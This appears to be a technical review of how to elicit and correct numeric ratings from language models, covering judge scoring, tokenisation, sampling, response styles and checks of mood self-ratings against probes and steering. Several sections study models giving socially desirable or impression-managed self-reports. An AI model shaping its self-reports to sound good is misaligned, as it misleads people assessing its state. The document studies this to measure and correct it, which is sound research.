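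The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs each model judged correctly when it rated the answers separately, with and without first writing a short explanation.

| Judge model | Mode, immediate | Mean, immediate | Mode, after reasoning | Mean, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
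| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 64.6 |

Ties explain most of the mean's advantage. Among immediate ratings on the 9-point scale, the mode gave both answers the same rating in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. In those pairs, the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. In the remaining pairs, the mode and the mean were almost equally accurate. Each tie counts as half correct, so getting 72% of GPT-4o's ties right adds about 3.7 percentage points to its accuracy, nearly all of the four-point gain.

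An obvious remedy for ties is a longer scale, so Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 99 points. These are the shares of pairs that ended in a tie, again for immediate ratings on RewardBench:

| Summary | GPT-4o, 9 points | GPT-4o, 99 points | Llama, 9 points | Llama, 99 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 17% | 20% | 35% | 24% |
| Median | 17% | 9% | 29% | 11% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole number | 16% | 3% | 26% | 7% |

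The longer scale greatly reduced ties for the median and the rounded mean, but GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied slightly more often than on the shorter scale. This is probably due to the same preference for round numbers that Dai and Wang found in confidence ratings. When GPT-4o rated MT-Bench answers on the 99-point scale after reasoning, a multiple of five received 3.6% of the probability on average, and a number adjacent to a multiple of five received 0.2%. The most probable rating is nearly always a multiple of five, while the mean averages over the whole distribution.

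The extra points did not make the mean itself more accurate. Its accuracy with immediate ratings fell from 88.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3% for Llama. A designer who can read the probabilities therefore has little reason to use a very long scale. One who needs whole numbers would do better to round the mean than to take the mode.

Wang and colleagues also compared two ways to combine a model's judgments when a question has two versions. They showed the model each pair of answers in both orders, then either averaged the two judgment distributions before choosing a winner or chose a winner in each order and combined the verdicts. When Llama reasoned before judging and could declare a tie, averaging first raised the mode's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1% but made no difference to the mean's. Averaging first also suits a self-rating asked for in two wordings, since a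 weak answer to one wording shouldn't count as much as a firm answer to the other.

GPT-4o's rating distributions for helpfulness and correctness were somewhat wider when human raters disagreed more. The rank correlation between spread and disagreement was 0.24 for helpfulness, 0.36 for correctness and close to zero for verbosity. A wide distribution is a reason to look at an answer more closely, but it is a weak measure of how debatable the rating is.

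However, using the probability-weighted mean may not improve a self-rating. If the model's mood doesn't affect the probabilities, the mean will be precise but won't measure mood.

### Why written reasoning removes much of the gain

Across the four models in the table of accuracies, the mean was on average 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the mode when the model answered immediately, but only 2.3 points more accurate when it reasoned first. Reasoning narrowed the answer distributions, so they held less information beyond the mode. In GPT-4o's ratings of RewardBench answers, the average standard deviation fell from about 0.8 points on the 9-point scale to about 0.3.

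This happens because the model settles on a view while it writes. If the explanation ends with "a solid answer with minor flaws", nearly all of the probability may go to 7, even if the model could just as easily have written an explanation that led to 5. The uncertainty is still there, but it now lies in which explanation the model writes. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for grading image and video captions, expresses this as an average over all possible explanations $R_j$:

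$$p(i) = \sum_j p(i \mid R_j)\,p(R_j)$$

Reading the probabilities after one explanation gives only $p(i \mid R_j)$ for that explanation. *G-VEval* treats this as good enough when different explanations lead to nearly the same expected rating. When they don't, a single reading can mislead. If half of a model's explanations lead to a 6 with probability 1 and the other half to an 8 with probability 1, any single reading will put all the probability on one rating, even though the expected rating over all explanations is 7. To estimate that overall expected rating, the designer has to sample several explanations and average the expected ratings that follow them.

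Wang and colleagues generated one explanation per judgement, using greedy decoding, and tried one reasoning prompt per format. Averaging over several explanations might have restored some of the lost accuracy. Reasoning did help the small models when they had to name the better of two answers. In that format, Prometheus scored 75.4% on MT-Bench with reasoning and 33.4% without it.

Self-ratings give designers another reason to ask for the number first. If a model has already written a paragraph about its mood, it can base the rating on that paragraph, and the rating then fails Lindsey's condition of internality. A designer who also wants an explanation can ask for it after the rating, although the model will then be explaining whichever number it gave.

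### How much the choice matters in newer studies

Later work mostly supports the expected rating. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that weighting by probability usually beat greedy decoding, and that the best range of scores varied with the judge model and the dataset.

The size of the gain depends on what the ratings are for. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* that single sampled ratings can be unreliable. They had 12 judge models rate the same answers ten times at temperature 0.7. In the most consistent models, only 70–80% of the ratings matched the most frequent one, and in the least consistent models only 40–50% did.

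They then compared written ratings on a 10-point scale with probability-weighted ones, breaking ties between written ratings at random. On ten sets of paired answers, weighting raised average accuracy from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74% to 80% for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. But the two kinds of rating correlated about equally well with reference scores for individual answers. With Llama, the correlation was 0.60 for weighted ratings and 0.61 for written ones, and with Phi-4 it was 0.59 for both. Weighting helps most when the task is to separate items that would otherwise tie.

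Written and expected ratings can also be closely correlated. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked six open models with seven to nine billion parameters to rate 582 general statements, such as "Ducks lay eggs", on seven questions. Most questions used a scale from −3 to +3, and one used 0 to 100. The number a model wrote with greedy decoding correlated with its expected rating at 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and the question.

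Qwen3-8B had the highest correlations in that range, at 0.97 or more. The lowest was for OLMo-3-7B's ratings of whether a statement claimed too much. OLMo wrote its most probable answer for 97% of those statements, so the program was reading the right number, but that number left out much of the variation in the probabilities. Martorell's greedy mood ratings, which were nearly constant, left out even more.

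Abassy and colleagues used the expected ratings to find directions in the models' activations that corresponded to each question. When they repeated the analysis with the written ratings, the effects of steering barely changed. A designer who must use written ratings may therefore reach the same conclusions, especially with hundreds of varied items. The choice of rating is more likely to matter with a single question about mood and a model that nearly always answers 7.

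### When a number takes more than one token

Weighting made ratings much worse for one of Girrbach and colleagues' models, Qwen3 14B. Its average accuracy on paired answers fell from 74% with written ratings to 64% with weighted ones. In ranking answers from 22 different models, the weighted ratings had a slightly negative rank correlation (−0.15), compared with 0.40 for written ratings. A probe trained on Qwen3 14B's activations reached 78% on the paired answers, so the model did represent which answers were better.

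Girrbach and colleagues attribute the failure to poorly calibrated probabilities, but tokenisation could produce the same pattern. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so 10 becomes a "1" followed by a "0". If a program reads only the first token, it will record the best possible rating as the worst. Llama 3.3 has a single token for 10 and would not be affected.

The correct calculation multiplies the probabilities along the way:

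$$P(10) = P(\text{"1"}) \times P(\text{"0"} \mid \text{"1"}), \qquad P(1) = P(\text{"1"}) \times P(\text{end} \mid \text{"1"})$$

For example, a model might assign probability 0.5 to "1", 0.3 to "9" and 0.2 to "8" as the first token. If a "0" follows the "1" in 96% of cases and the answer ends there in the other 4%, the probability of 10 is 0.48 and the probability of 1 is 0.02. The expected rating is then 9.12. A program that treats every initial "1" as a rating of 1 would report 4.8.

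With a tokenizer that splits digits, a 0–20 scale needs three readings: one for the first digit, one after "1" and one after "2". A 0–100 scale needs eleven, because any digit from 1 to 9 can be followed by another, and "10" can be followed by a second zero. An interface that only returns probabilities for the tokens the model chose can't supply the other readings. A 0–9 scale avoids this problem because it needs only one reading.

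Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer when numbers take more than one token, as Abassy and colleagues point out, because the most probable first token may not begin the most probable number. Suppose a model puts 45% of its probability on 85 and 55% on numbers in the seventies, with no more than 20% on any one of them. Greedy decoding chooses "7" first and can no longer reach 85, the most probable answer.

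### Invalid answers and sampling settings

A program also has to find the rating in the output and recognise when there isn't one. For open models that answered immediately, Wang and colleagues began the answer for the model with a phrase such as "Rating A:", so that the next token had to be the rating. Otherwise, they looked for the prescribed format or took the last position at which rating tokens had more than half the probability. If they found no rating, they recorded the lowest score, 1.

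That default is harmless if it rarely applies, but it would be a serious mistake in a self-rating, where a refusal to answer would count as extreme unhappiness. *ReGround* (2026), which uses a model to decide whether a passage is relevant, handles invalid answers better. Its program ignores spaces around the answer, repeats the request if the answer is invalid, and marks the item as failed after a fixed number of attempts. For self-ratings, the designer should also count the failures, since repeating a question until the model gives a number hides its tendency not to give one. Starting the answer for the model has the same drawback and leaves no natural place for "I can't tell".

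Numbers outside the scale should be handled the same way. Turning a 12 into a 10 assumes that the model meant the maximum, when it may have misread the scale. Such answers can be frequent, as they were on the scale from 3 to 38 in Dai and Wang's experiment. Decimals are harder to notice, because a program that reads only the first token will read 7.5 as 7. The prompt should specify a whole number, and the program should check that the answer ends after it.

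If the designer samples ratings, the settings affect the average as well as the amount of noise. At temperature $T$, the model draws rating $i$ with probability

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at any temperature other than 1 changes the probabilities. In the example of the two conversations, with expected ratings of 7.4 and 6.6, a temperature of 0.5 turns the split of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31. The difference between the average ratings is 0.8 at temperature 1, but it shrinks to 0.62 at temperature 0.5 and grows to 0.90 at temperature 2. It disappears as the temperature approaches 0. Studies that sample at different temperatures therefore estimate different quantities.

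Top-p is a setting that restricts sampling to the most probable tokens. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, explains that a value of 0.1 limits the choice to the tokens that make up the top 10% of the probability. Suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 0.92 and 2 a probability of 0.08, so that its expected rating is 6.6. With a top-p of 0.9, it will answer 7 every time, however many samples are drawn. To estimate the expected rating, the designer should set both temperature and top-p to 1.

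### Which interfaces return probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read the whole answer distribution. Commercial interfaces return only part of it, and may return none of it for reasoning models, which think before they answer.

OpenAI's API returns the probabilities of at most 20 tokens at each position, which is usually enough for a short scale but not always for a long one. When GPT-4o gave immediate ratings on Wang and colleagues' 99-point scale, the rating tokens among the top 20 accounted for only 88–90% of the probability on average. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to 100% assumes that the missing 10–12% is distributed in the same way as the rest.

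For the GPT-6 family, access to token probabilities depends on whether the model can answer without reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for token probabilities, temperature and top-p from any request unless its reasoning effort is "none".

| Model | Can answer without reasoning | Token probabilities and sampling settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | no | not supported |
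| GPT-6.1 Sol | no | not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | yes | only without reasoning |
| GPT-6 Sol | yes | only without reasoning |
| GPT-6 Luna | yes | only without reasoning |

With GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, a designer can't read the answer distribution or set the sampling temperature. The older models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which don't reason before answering, are still on OpenAI's list.

Access to probabilities can also change between model versions. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer reports that GPT-5 models rejected requests for log probabilities with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", while GPT-5.1 returned some. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, the developer Jiri_Podivin received an error when requesting probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. A reply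 on Google's forum confirmed that this interface did not support them yet, though the exchange concerns an older model and only one way of accessing it. Before choosing a scale, a designer should send a test request to the exact model and interface the study will use.

### How many samples to draw

Repeated sampling works with any model that returns text. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) used it in G-Eval instead of reading probabilities, running the judge 20 times at temperature 1 to estimate how likely each score was. OpenAI's API can return up to 128 answers to one request, though not every model supports every setting and OpenAI charges for all the generated text.

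With reasoning models, sampling has an advantage over reading the probabilities once. Each sample comes with new reasoning, so the average covers different lines of thought as well as different final numbers. But the designer may not know the temperature, in which case two models could differ in how randomly they sample as well as in their ratings.

The number of samples depends on the size of the difference that matters. If single ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, detecting a true difference of $d$ between two conversations in four out of five attempts, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

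$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

samples from each conversation.

| Difference to detect | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 7 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.4 points | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.2 points | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |

Twenty samples are plenty to distinguish the two conversations with expected ratings of 7.4 and 6.6, but far too few to detect a difference of 0.2 points. They can also miss unusual answers, since a rating with a probability of 5% has a 36% chance of never appearing. A small sample is therefore a poor way to find out whether a model occasionally reports extreme distress.

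If the aim is to estimate a model's average rating over many conversations, it is better to sample more conversations than to repeat the question in each one. With $m$ conversations and $n$ samples from each, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}{m}}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the expected ratings between conversations. Suppose $\tau$ is 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the budget allows 400 answers. Twenty samples from each of 20 conversations give a standard error of 0.23, while one sample from each of 400 conversations gives 0.06. Repeated samples are worth paying for when the designer needs an accurate rating for each conversation, for example to compare it with a probe reading taken at the same moment.

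## Detecting and correcting response styles

Asking a model the same question 20 times gives a more precise average, but it doesn't correct for any tendency the model has to choose high numbers. Psychologists face the same problem with people and have developed ways to measure and remove some response styles. Most of these methods also work on language models. They are least effective against the tendency to give whichever answer sounds best, which is a serious concern for questions about mood.

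### The main styles in people

Most research concerns four styles.

| Style | What the rater does | Usual measure | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing (acquiescence) | agrees with statements whatever they say | average answer to equal numbers of statements and their opposites | 32–52% |
| Extreme | picks the ends of the scale | share of answers at either end | 25–30% |
| Middle | picks the midpoint | share of answers at the midpoint | 11–33% |
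| Socially desirable | picks the answer that makes a good impression | difference between answering honestly and answering to impress | no estimate given |

The percentages come from earlier studies cited in *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* (Kutscher, Crayen and Eid, 2017). One person can show more than one style. For example, people who often choose extremes also tend to agree or disagree with statements regardless of their content. Kutscher and colleagues also cite an estimate that response styles account for up to 25% of the variation in scores.

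Simply counting extreme answers can confuse content with style, because a very happy person will honestly choose the top option on every question about happiness. In *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* (2022), the share of extreme answers correlated at 0.59 to 0.73 with emotional intelligence scores. The researchers therefore measured extreme style as only the part of this share that those scores and people's tendency to agree could not predict.

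### How a style raises reliability

Cronbach's alpha depends on the number of questions $k$ and the average correlation $\bar r$ between the answers to them:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Suppose three models rate their agreement with ten statements such as "I am content" on a 7-point scale. The first model answers 4 to everything, the second 5 and the third 6. Every pair of statements correlates perfectly across the models, so Cronbach's alpha is 1. But the ratings only show which number each model tends to choose, and could carry no information about contentment.

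Researchers can detect this with reverse-keyed items, which are statements with the opposite meaning, such as "I am discontented". They flip the answers to these items before averaging (7 becomes 1, 6 becomes 2, and so on). If five of the ten statements were reversed, the apparent difference between the three models would vanish, because each would average 4.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) found this pattern in 56 models. They used 29 measures of personality and attitudes to risk, some with no reversed items and some with half of their items reversed. On measures with few or no reversed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a good questionnaire. On measures with half of their items reversed,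 the average correlation fell to about zero and alpha was sometimes negative. Across the 29 measures, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' consistency, compared with −0.41 for people.

Models sometimes misread negations, but this doesn't explain the result. When Meyer and colleagues left out the reversed personality items that contained a negation, the models' answers showed nearly the same pattern.

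### Separating agreement from content

The standard correction for a tendency to agree uses a statement and its opposite. Suppose a model gives 6 to "I am content" and 5 to "I am not content" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Flipping the second answer gives 3, so the content score is the average of 6 and 3, which is 4.5. The average of the two raw answers is 5.5. Without a tendency to agree, that average would be 4, because the model would disagree with one statement as much as it agreed with the other. The extra 1.5 measures the tendency.

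In general, if $F$ is the answer to the statement, $R$ the answer to its opposite and $m$ the midpoint, then

$$\text{content} = m + \frac{F-R}{2}, \qquad \text{lean} = \frac{F+R}{2} - m$$

This correction assumes that the lean adds the same amount to both answers, which fails near the ends of the scale. A model with a content level of 6 and a lean of 2 would answer 8 and 4, but the scale stops at 7, so it answers 7 and 4. The correction then gives a content score of 5.5 and a lean of 1.5, both too low.

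The two statements must also be true opposites. A model that feels nothing in particular could reasonably disagree with both "I am happy" and "I am miserable", and the formula would count this as a tendency to disagree. Wording the second statement as "I am not content" leaves no middle ground but adds a negation. A designer can use several pairs with different wordings, which also averages out errors on single questions.

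The same arithmetic shows how much a lean contributes to differences between respondents. Content moves $F$ and $R$ in opposite directions and a lean moves them in the same direction, so across respondents

$$\text{Cov}(F,R) = \sigma^2_{\text{lean}} - \sigma^2_{\text{content}}$$

Ignoring noise, the lean's share of the variance is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $F$ and $R$. In 20,993 people who took a 300-item personality questionnaire, $\rho$ was between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits, so the lean accounted for 9–16% of the variance. For the 56 models, $\rho$ was between 0.61 and 0.81, so the lean accounted for 81–90%.

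The 81–90% figure describes differences between models, not the share of any one rating that is bias. The models' content scores all lay close to the middle of the scale, and when content varies so little, even a modest bias can account for most of the differences between models.

### Mixture and tree models

Reversed items can't correct a preference for the extremes or the middle. A model that always picks an end might answer 7 to an item and 1 to its reverse, which produces a lean of zero and a content score of 7 even if the model is only mildly contented. Item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes Rasch analysis, offers two main ways to deal with this.

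Mixture models sort respondents into groups that use the scale differently and estimate separate thresholds for each group. In a group that favours extremes, a 10 out of 10 covers a wide range of levels, so it is weaker evidence of a very high level than a 10 from another group. Kutscher and colleagues applied this method to 7,036 Australian employees who had rated five aspects of their jobs from 0 to 10. The best model had three groups, and none used all 11 points properly. The largest group, 40% of the employees, distinguished up to six levels. The other two distinguished fewer and favoured the extremes.

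Tree models break each answer into a series of decisions. In the four-point version described in *Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models* (2023), a respondent first decides whether to agree or disagree, and then whether to do so strongly. The first decision depends on the trait and the second on the respondent's tendency to choose extreme answers. A 7-point scale would need an earlier decision about whether to take a side.

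A related method gives each person a score for response style as well as for the trait. *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models* (Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger, 2026) applied this method and a tree model to the answers of 477 people who had rated their own awareness of how they think. The correlations between the traits and the styles were only small with both methods, and both adjusted the trait scores of people who favoured the middle or the extremes.

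All of these methods need many answers from many respondents, and a single language model is only one respondent. A designer could count separate conversations as separate respondents, but only if the model's state differs between them. The simple tree also treats strength of agreement as purely a matter of style, so a model that answers 7 because it is extremely content would look like one that prefers extreme answers.

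### Whether models lean towards "yes" or "no"

Early studies disagreed about whether models share the human tendency to agree. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023) found that every model they tested agreed too much. Their results convert to a lean, as measured above, of 0.3 points on a 5-point scale for GPT-4 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, compared with about zero for people. Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) compared nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions. They found that models generally did not reproduce human response biases, as Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) report in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*.

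In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) concluded that models lean towards the word "no" in English, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. Braun gave five models legal texts and asked them either to choose between two options, such as "valid" and "void", or to answer a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this clause valid?" In English, all five chose the second option more often when they could do so by answering "no", by between 31% and 203%. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

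The published counts don't support that last claim. Braun also asked questions such as "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", to which "no" means that the clause is valid. When given both options, GPT-4o had chosen the first ("valid" in this example) 2,129 times out of 3,394, so a consistent model would have answered "no" about 2,129 times. GPT-4o answered "no" only 1,476 times. Braun treats this as an increase by comparing it with the 1,265 times GPT-4o had chosen the second option, but "no" in the new question meant the first option. All five models answered "no" less often than consistency required.

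The English results therefore look more like a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. They could also come from a preference for the first option in the original question, because Braun always listed the same option first.

*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) provides better evidence for a preference for "no". Five models, each playing a series of survey respondents, judged whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative. When the answers were the letters K and L, with their meanings swapped in half of the trials, the models called 24.6% of the headlines positive. When asked "Is this headline positive?", they called 23.2% positive. But when asked "Is this headline negative?", they answered "no" 59.3% of the time, which implied that most headlines were positive.

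Lu and colleagues also found that yes-or-no answers can't replace ratings. The models supported 74.5% of value statements when they rated them from 0 to 10, counting ratings above 5 as support, but 60.7% when they had to answer yes or no.

Newer models don't seem to all lean the same way. Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models logic questions, some with the correct answer "yes" and others "no". Most models favoured one word regardless of the logic, but the favoured word varied by model. Meyer and colleagues likewise found models leaning towards both ends of the rating scale. The ten proprietary models in their study, including Claude and GPT-5.4 models, leaned less than the open ones. The proprietary models' median lean matched that of individual people for two personality traits and was about twice as large for two others.

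A designer therefore can't subtract a standard amount from every model's ratings. It also isn't safe to use the response bias measured on one questionnaire to correct another, because the bias was more stable within a questionnaire than between different kinds of measure.

### Models compared with a human sample

In their August 2026 audit, *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured several response styles at once. They asked 37 models to imitate Lithuanian employees, using real profiles with details such as age, job and education. They then compared the models' answers to 68 questions about work with those of 263 real employees.

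| Measure | Models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.24 human standard deviations higher |
| Answers at the ends of the scale | 22 percentage points fewer |
| Answers at the midpoint | 17 percentage points more |
| Spread of one respondent's answers | 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 |
| Average answer | 0.49 points lower |

The agreement measure used only questionnaires with reversed items. It was higher in 29 of the 37 models than in people, but ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Avoiding the ends of the scale was a larger and more widespread problem, even with an instruction in the prompt to use the full range. In pilot runs without that instruction, several models mostly answered 3 on the 5-point scales.

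This caution may be reasonable in an imitation task. Someone who knows only a stranger's age, job and education has little reason to guess that the stranger strongly agrees with anything. The audit is therefore weak evidence that models avoid extremes when they rate themselves.

A repeated test of 31 models by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė seems to contradict Meyer and colleagues. In every model, answers to ordinary and reversed items correlated negatively, as they do in people. The results probably differ because Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had each model imitate many people with different attitudes and compared the answers within that model, while Meyer and colleagues compared models that had no profile to imitate. Models can evidently answer reversed items sensibly when they have different content to report, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to track one model's mood across conversations.

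### Answers that sound good

Reversed items do not remove social desirability bias. A model trained to sound content may answer 7 to "I am content" and 1 to "I am not content". Its lean toward agreeing is zero and its content score is 7, the same as for a model that really is content.

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha et al., 2024) found that models' personality scores skewed towards the desirable end. Reversing all the items reduced GPT-4's skew from 0.81 points to 0.38. A tendency to agree may have produced some of the skew, but much of it remained after the reversal.

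Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities and completed a questionnaire twice, once told to answer honestly and once told to make the best possible impression. When the models rated statements one at a time, the instruction to make a good impression moved scores on all five personality traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

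Okada and colleagues then paired statements that sounded almost equally desirable but described different traits, and asked which was more accurate and by how much. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The scores matched the intended personalities less closely, though most correlations stayed at 0.5 or above. Part of that loss may come from having fewer answers, since pairing 60 statements produces only 30.

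The experiment measured how far models shift when told to impress, so it doesn't show how far they shift by default. Matched pairs are also of limited use for moods. A designer could ask whether "I feel calm" or "I feel curious" is more accurate, since both sound pleasant. But a welfare assessment has to determine whether the model feels good or bad, and statements about good and bad moods will rarely sound equally desirable.

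### Reversing the items and the scale

A designer can use reversed items by asking a model to rate its agreement with "I am content" and "I am not content" in separate copies of the same conversation. A model that agrees with both has failed the check. If its bias toward agreement is constant, reversing the second rating and averaging it with the first cancels the bias. But on a scale from 1 to 7, a model that answers 6 to everything will then get a contentment score of 4, which looks like a neutral mood, so the designer should report the bias alongside the score. Over many conversations, the raw ratings of the two statements should move in opposite directions. If they rise and fall together, the model isn't responding to the difference in meaning, and averaging can't correct the ratings.

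Reversing the direction of the scale tests for a preference for high or low numbers. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, which measures models' attitudes to utilitarian ethics. They asked 15 models to rate each statement under six versions of the instructions, some with 7 as "strongly agree" and others with 7 as "strongly disagree". They then converted the answers to a common direction and averaged them.

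A model that always writes 7 fails this test, because its converted answers are 7 and 1. Their average is 4, which again looks neutral. Marraffini and colleagues dropped 5 of their 30 measurements because the answers varied too much to be informative, although they chose the cut-off by eye.

Reversing the scale alone doesn't remove a tendency to agree, because a model that agrees with everything will follow the words "strongly agree" to whichever number they have. Combining both kinds of reversal separates the two leans. Suppose the model from the earlier example answers as follows:

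| Statement | Answer if 7 means "strongly agree" | Answer if 1 means "strongly agree" | Second answer, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am content" | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| "I am not content" | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The content score is 4.5 in both directions. The lean is 1.5 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second. A preference for agreement raises both leans, while a preference for high numbers raises the first and lowers the second. The agreement lean is therefore the average of the two, 1.0, and the number lean is half their difference, 0.5. If the designer had asked only about "I am content" and averaged over the two directions, the score would still have been one point too high, at 5.5.

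Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the scale for every question did not remove the false consistency in models' answers. They suggest reversing it for only half of the questions. This might serve the same purpose as reversed items without new wording, but nobody had tested it when they wrote.

### Shuffled options and questions without content

Models may also favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) proposed that a self-assessment is valid only if the answers stay the same when the options are reordered. OPT-13B, an early open model from Meta, clearly failed this test. Reversing the order lowered one of its five personality scores from 3.55 to 2.38 on a 5-point scale.

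The designer can list the options from 7 down to 1 while keeping the meaning of each number. If the options are words labeled with letters, seven rotations of the list put each option in each position once. Averaging the ratings across these rotations removes a modest preference for a position. But a model that always picks the first option will choose each of the seven levels once and average exactly 4, so the designer should check the individual answers before trusting the average.

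A content-free question measures which numbers the model tends to give when there is nothing to rate. For example, the designer might invent a word and ask how "florbic" the model feels from 0 to 9. The "happy" rating fails this check if its distribution looks much like the one for "florbic", or if the two ratings rise and fall together across conversations. Averaging the two ratings would only add more of the model's tendency to give certain numbers.

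Dividing it out may work better. Hasan and colleagues describe a method by Zhao and colleagues (2021), who estimated a model's preference for each answer from an input without content and then corrected for it. This greatly improved accuracy in classification tasks. If $p(i)$ is the probability of rating $i$ for the real question and $p_0(i)$ its probability for the content-free one, the corrected distribution is

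$$p'(i) = \frac{p(i)/p_0(i)}{\sum_j p(j)/p_0(j)}$$

For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the ratings 7, 5 and 3 when asked about happiness, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 when asked about the invented word. The corrected probabilities are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, and the expected rating falls from 6.0 to 5.3. The 7 loses weight because it is just as likely for the invented word. When $p_0(i)$ is tiny, a small error in it has a large effect on the correction. A made-up word may also sound pleasant or unpleasant, so it is worth trying several.

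### When a lean does no harm

A constant bias cancels out when a designer compares one model's ratings across conversations. If the bias adds 1.5 points to every rating, the difference between two ratings stays the same, as long as neither reaches the end of the scale.

*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) used a statistical model to separate such leans from more specific judgements. Ten open language models rated over 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness. The statistical model split each rating into an overall average, a part that all the language models shared for that word, the language model's general lean, its particular view of that word, and noise. The particular views accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, so language models differ in more than how they use the scale.

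The same approach would work for self-ratings, with conversations in place of words. Several models would rate their mood several times at the same points in the same conversations. Subtracting each model's general lean and the reaction that all the models share would leave the part specific to one model in one conversation, which would show how its ratings respond to events. That part could still reflect a learned way of talking about such conversations rather than a report of an internal state.

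## Testing self-ratings against the model's internal state

Ratings that rise and fall with events in a conversation may depend on an internal state of the model, or the model may produce them just by rereading the conversation. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by comparing ratings with probe outputs and by steering the model's activations. The most detailed comparison is Martorell's study, whose two versions reach very different conclusions.

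### What the first version reported

Martorell released the first version in March 2026. Its main experiments used one model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, in 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After each turn, a program averaged a probe's reading over the model's latest response, then prompted the model for a rating.

The rank correlation between probe readings and expected ratings over the 400 pairs was 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. Replacing the probes with random directions in the activations gave correlations between −0.11 and 0.17.

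Self-ratings and measures of the model's internal state can correlate just because both drift as a conversation goes on. To check for this, Martorell compared the 40 conversations at the same turn. At the first turn, the correlation was already 0.65 for impulsivity, 0.55 for interest and 0.52 for wellbeing. For focus, it was only 0.26, which was not statistically significant.

As expected, steering the activations towards the "happy" end of the wellbeing probe raised the happiness ratings, and steering them the other way lowered them. Ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus differed by 1.5 to 3.2 points between the strongest steering in each direction. Martorell took this as evidence that the ratings depend causally on the internal state, a property Lindsey calls grounding.

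In the larger LLaMA 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest, but 0.07 for impulsivity and −0.23 for focus. To show how the match improved with size, Martorell averaged the share of rating variance that each probe predicted, leaving out two cases in which steering had moved the ratings the wrong way. The averages were 0.12, 0.37 and 0.61 for the models with one, three and eight billion parameters. With the two cases included, they are 0.09, 0.37 and 0.46.

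Leaving out cases where steering worked backwards is reasonable if the cause was a bad probe. But a model that can't report its own impulsivity might produce the same result, so the filter may have removed failures of the ability under study.

The first version also reported that steering can improve a model's self-reports. As the steering moved from the "distracted" to the "focused" end of the focus probe, the share of variance in wellbeing ratings that the wellbeing probe could predict rose from 0.30 to 0.76. That need not mean that the model became a better observer of itself. Suppose a rating equals the state plus unrelated noise. If the state's variance is $S$ and the noise's variance is $N$, the predictable share is

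$$R^2 = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

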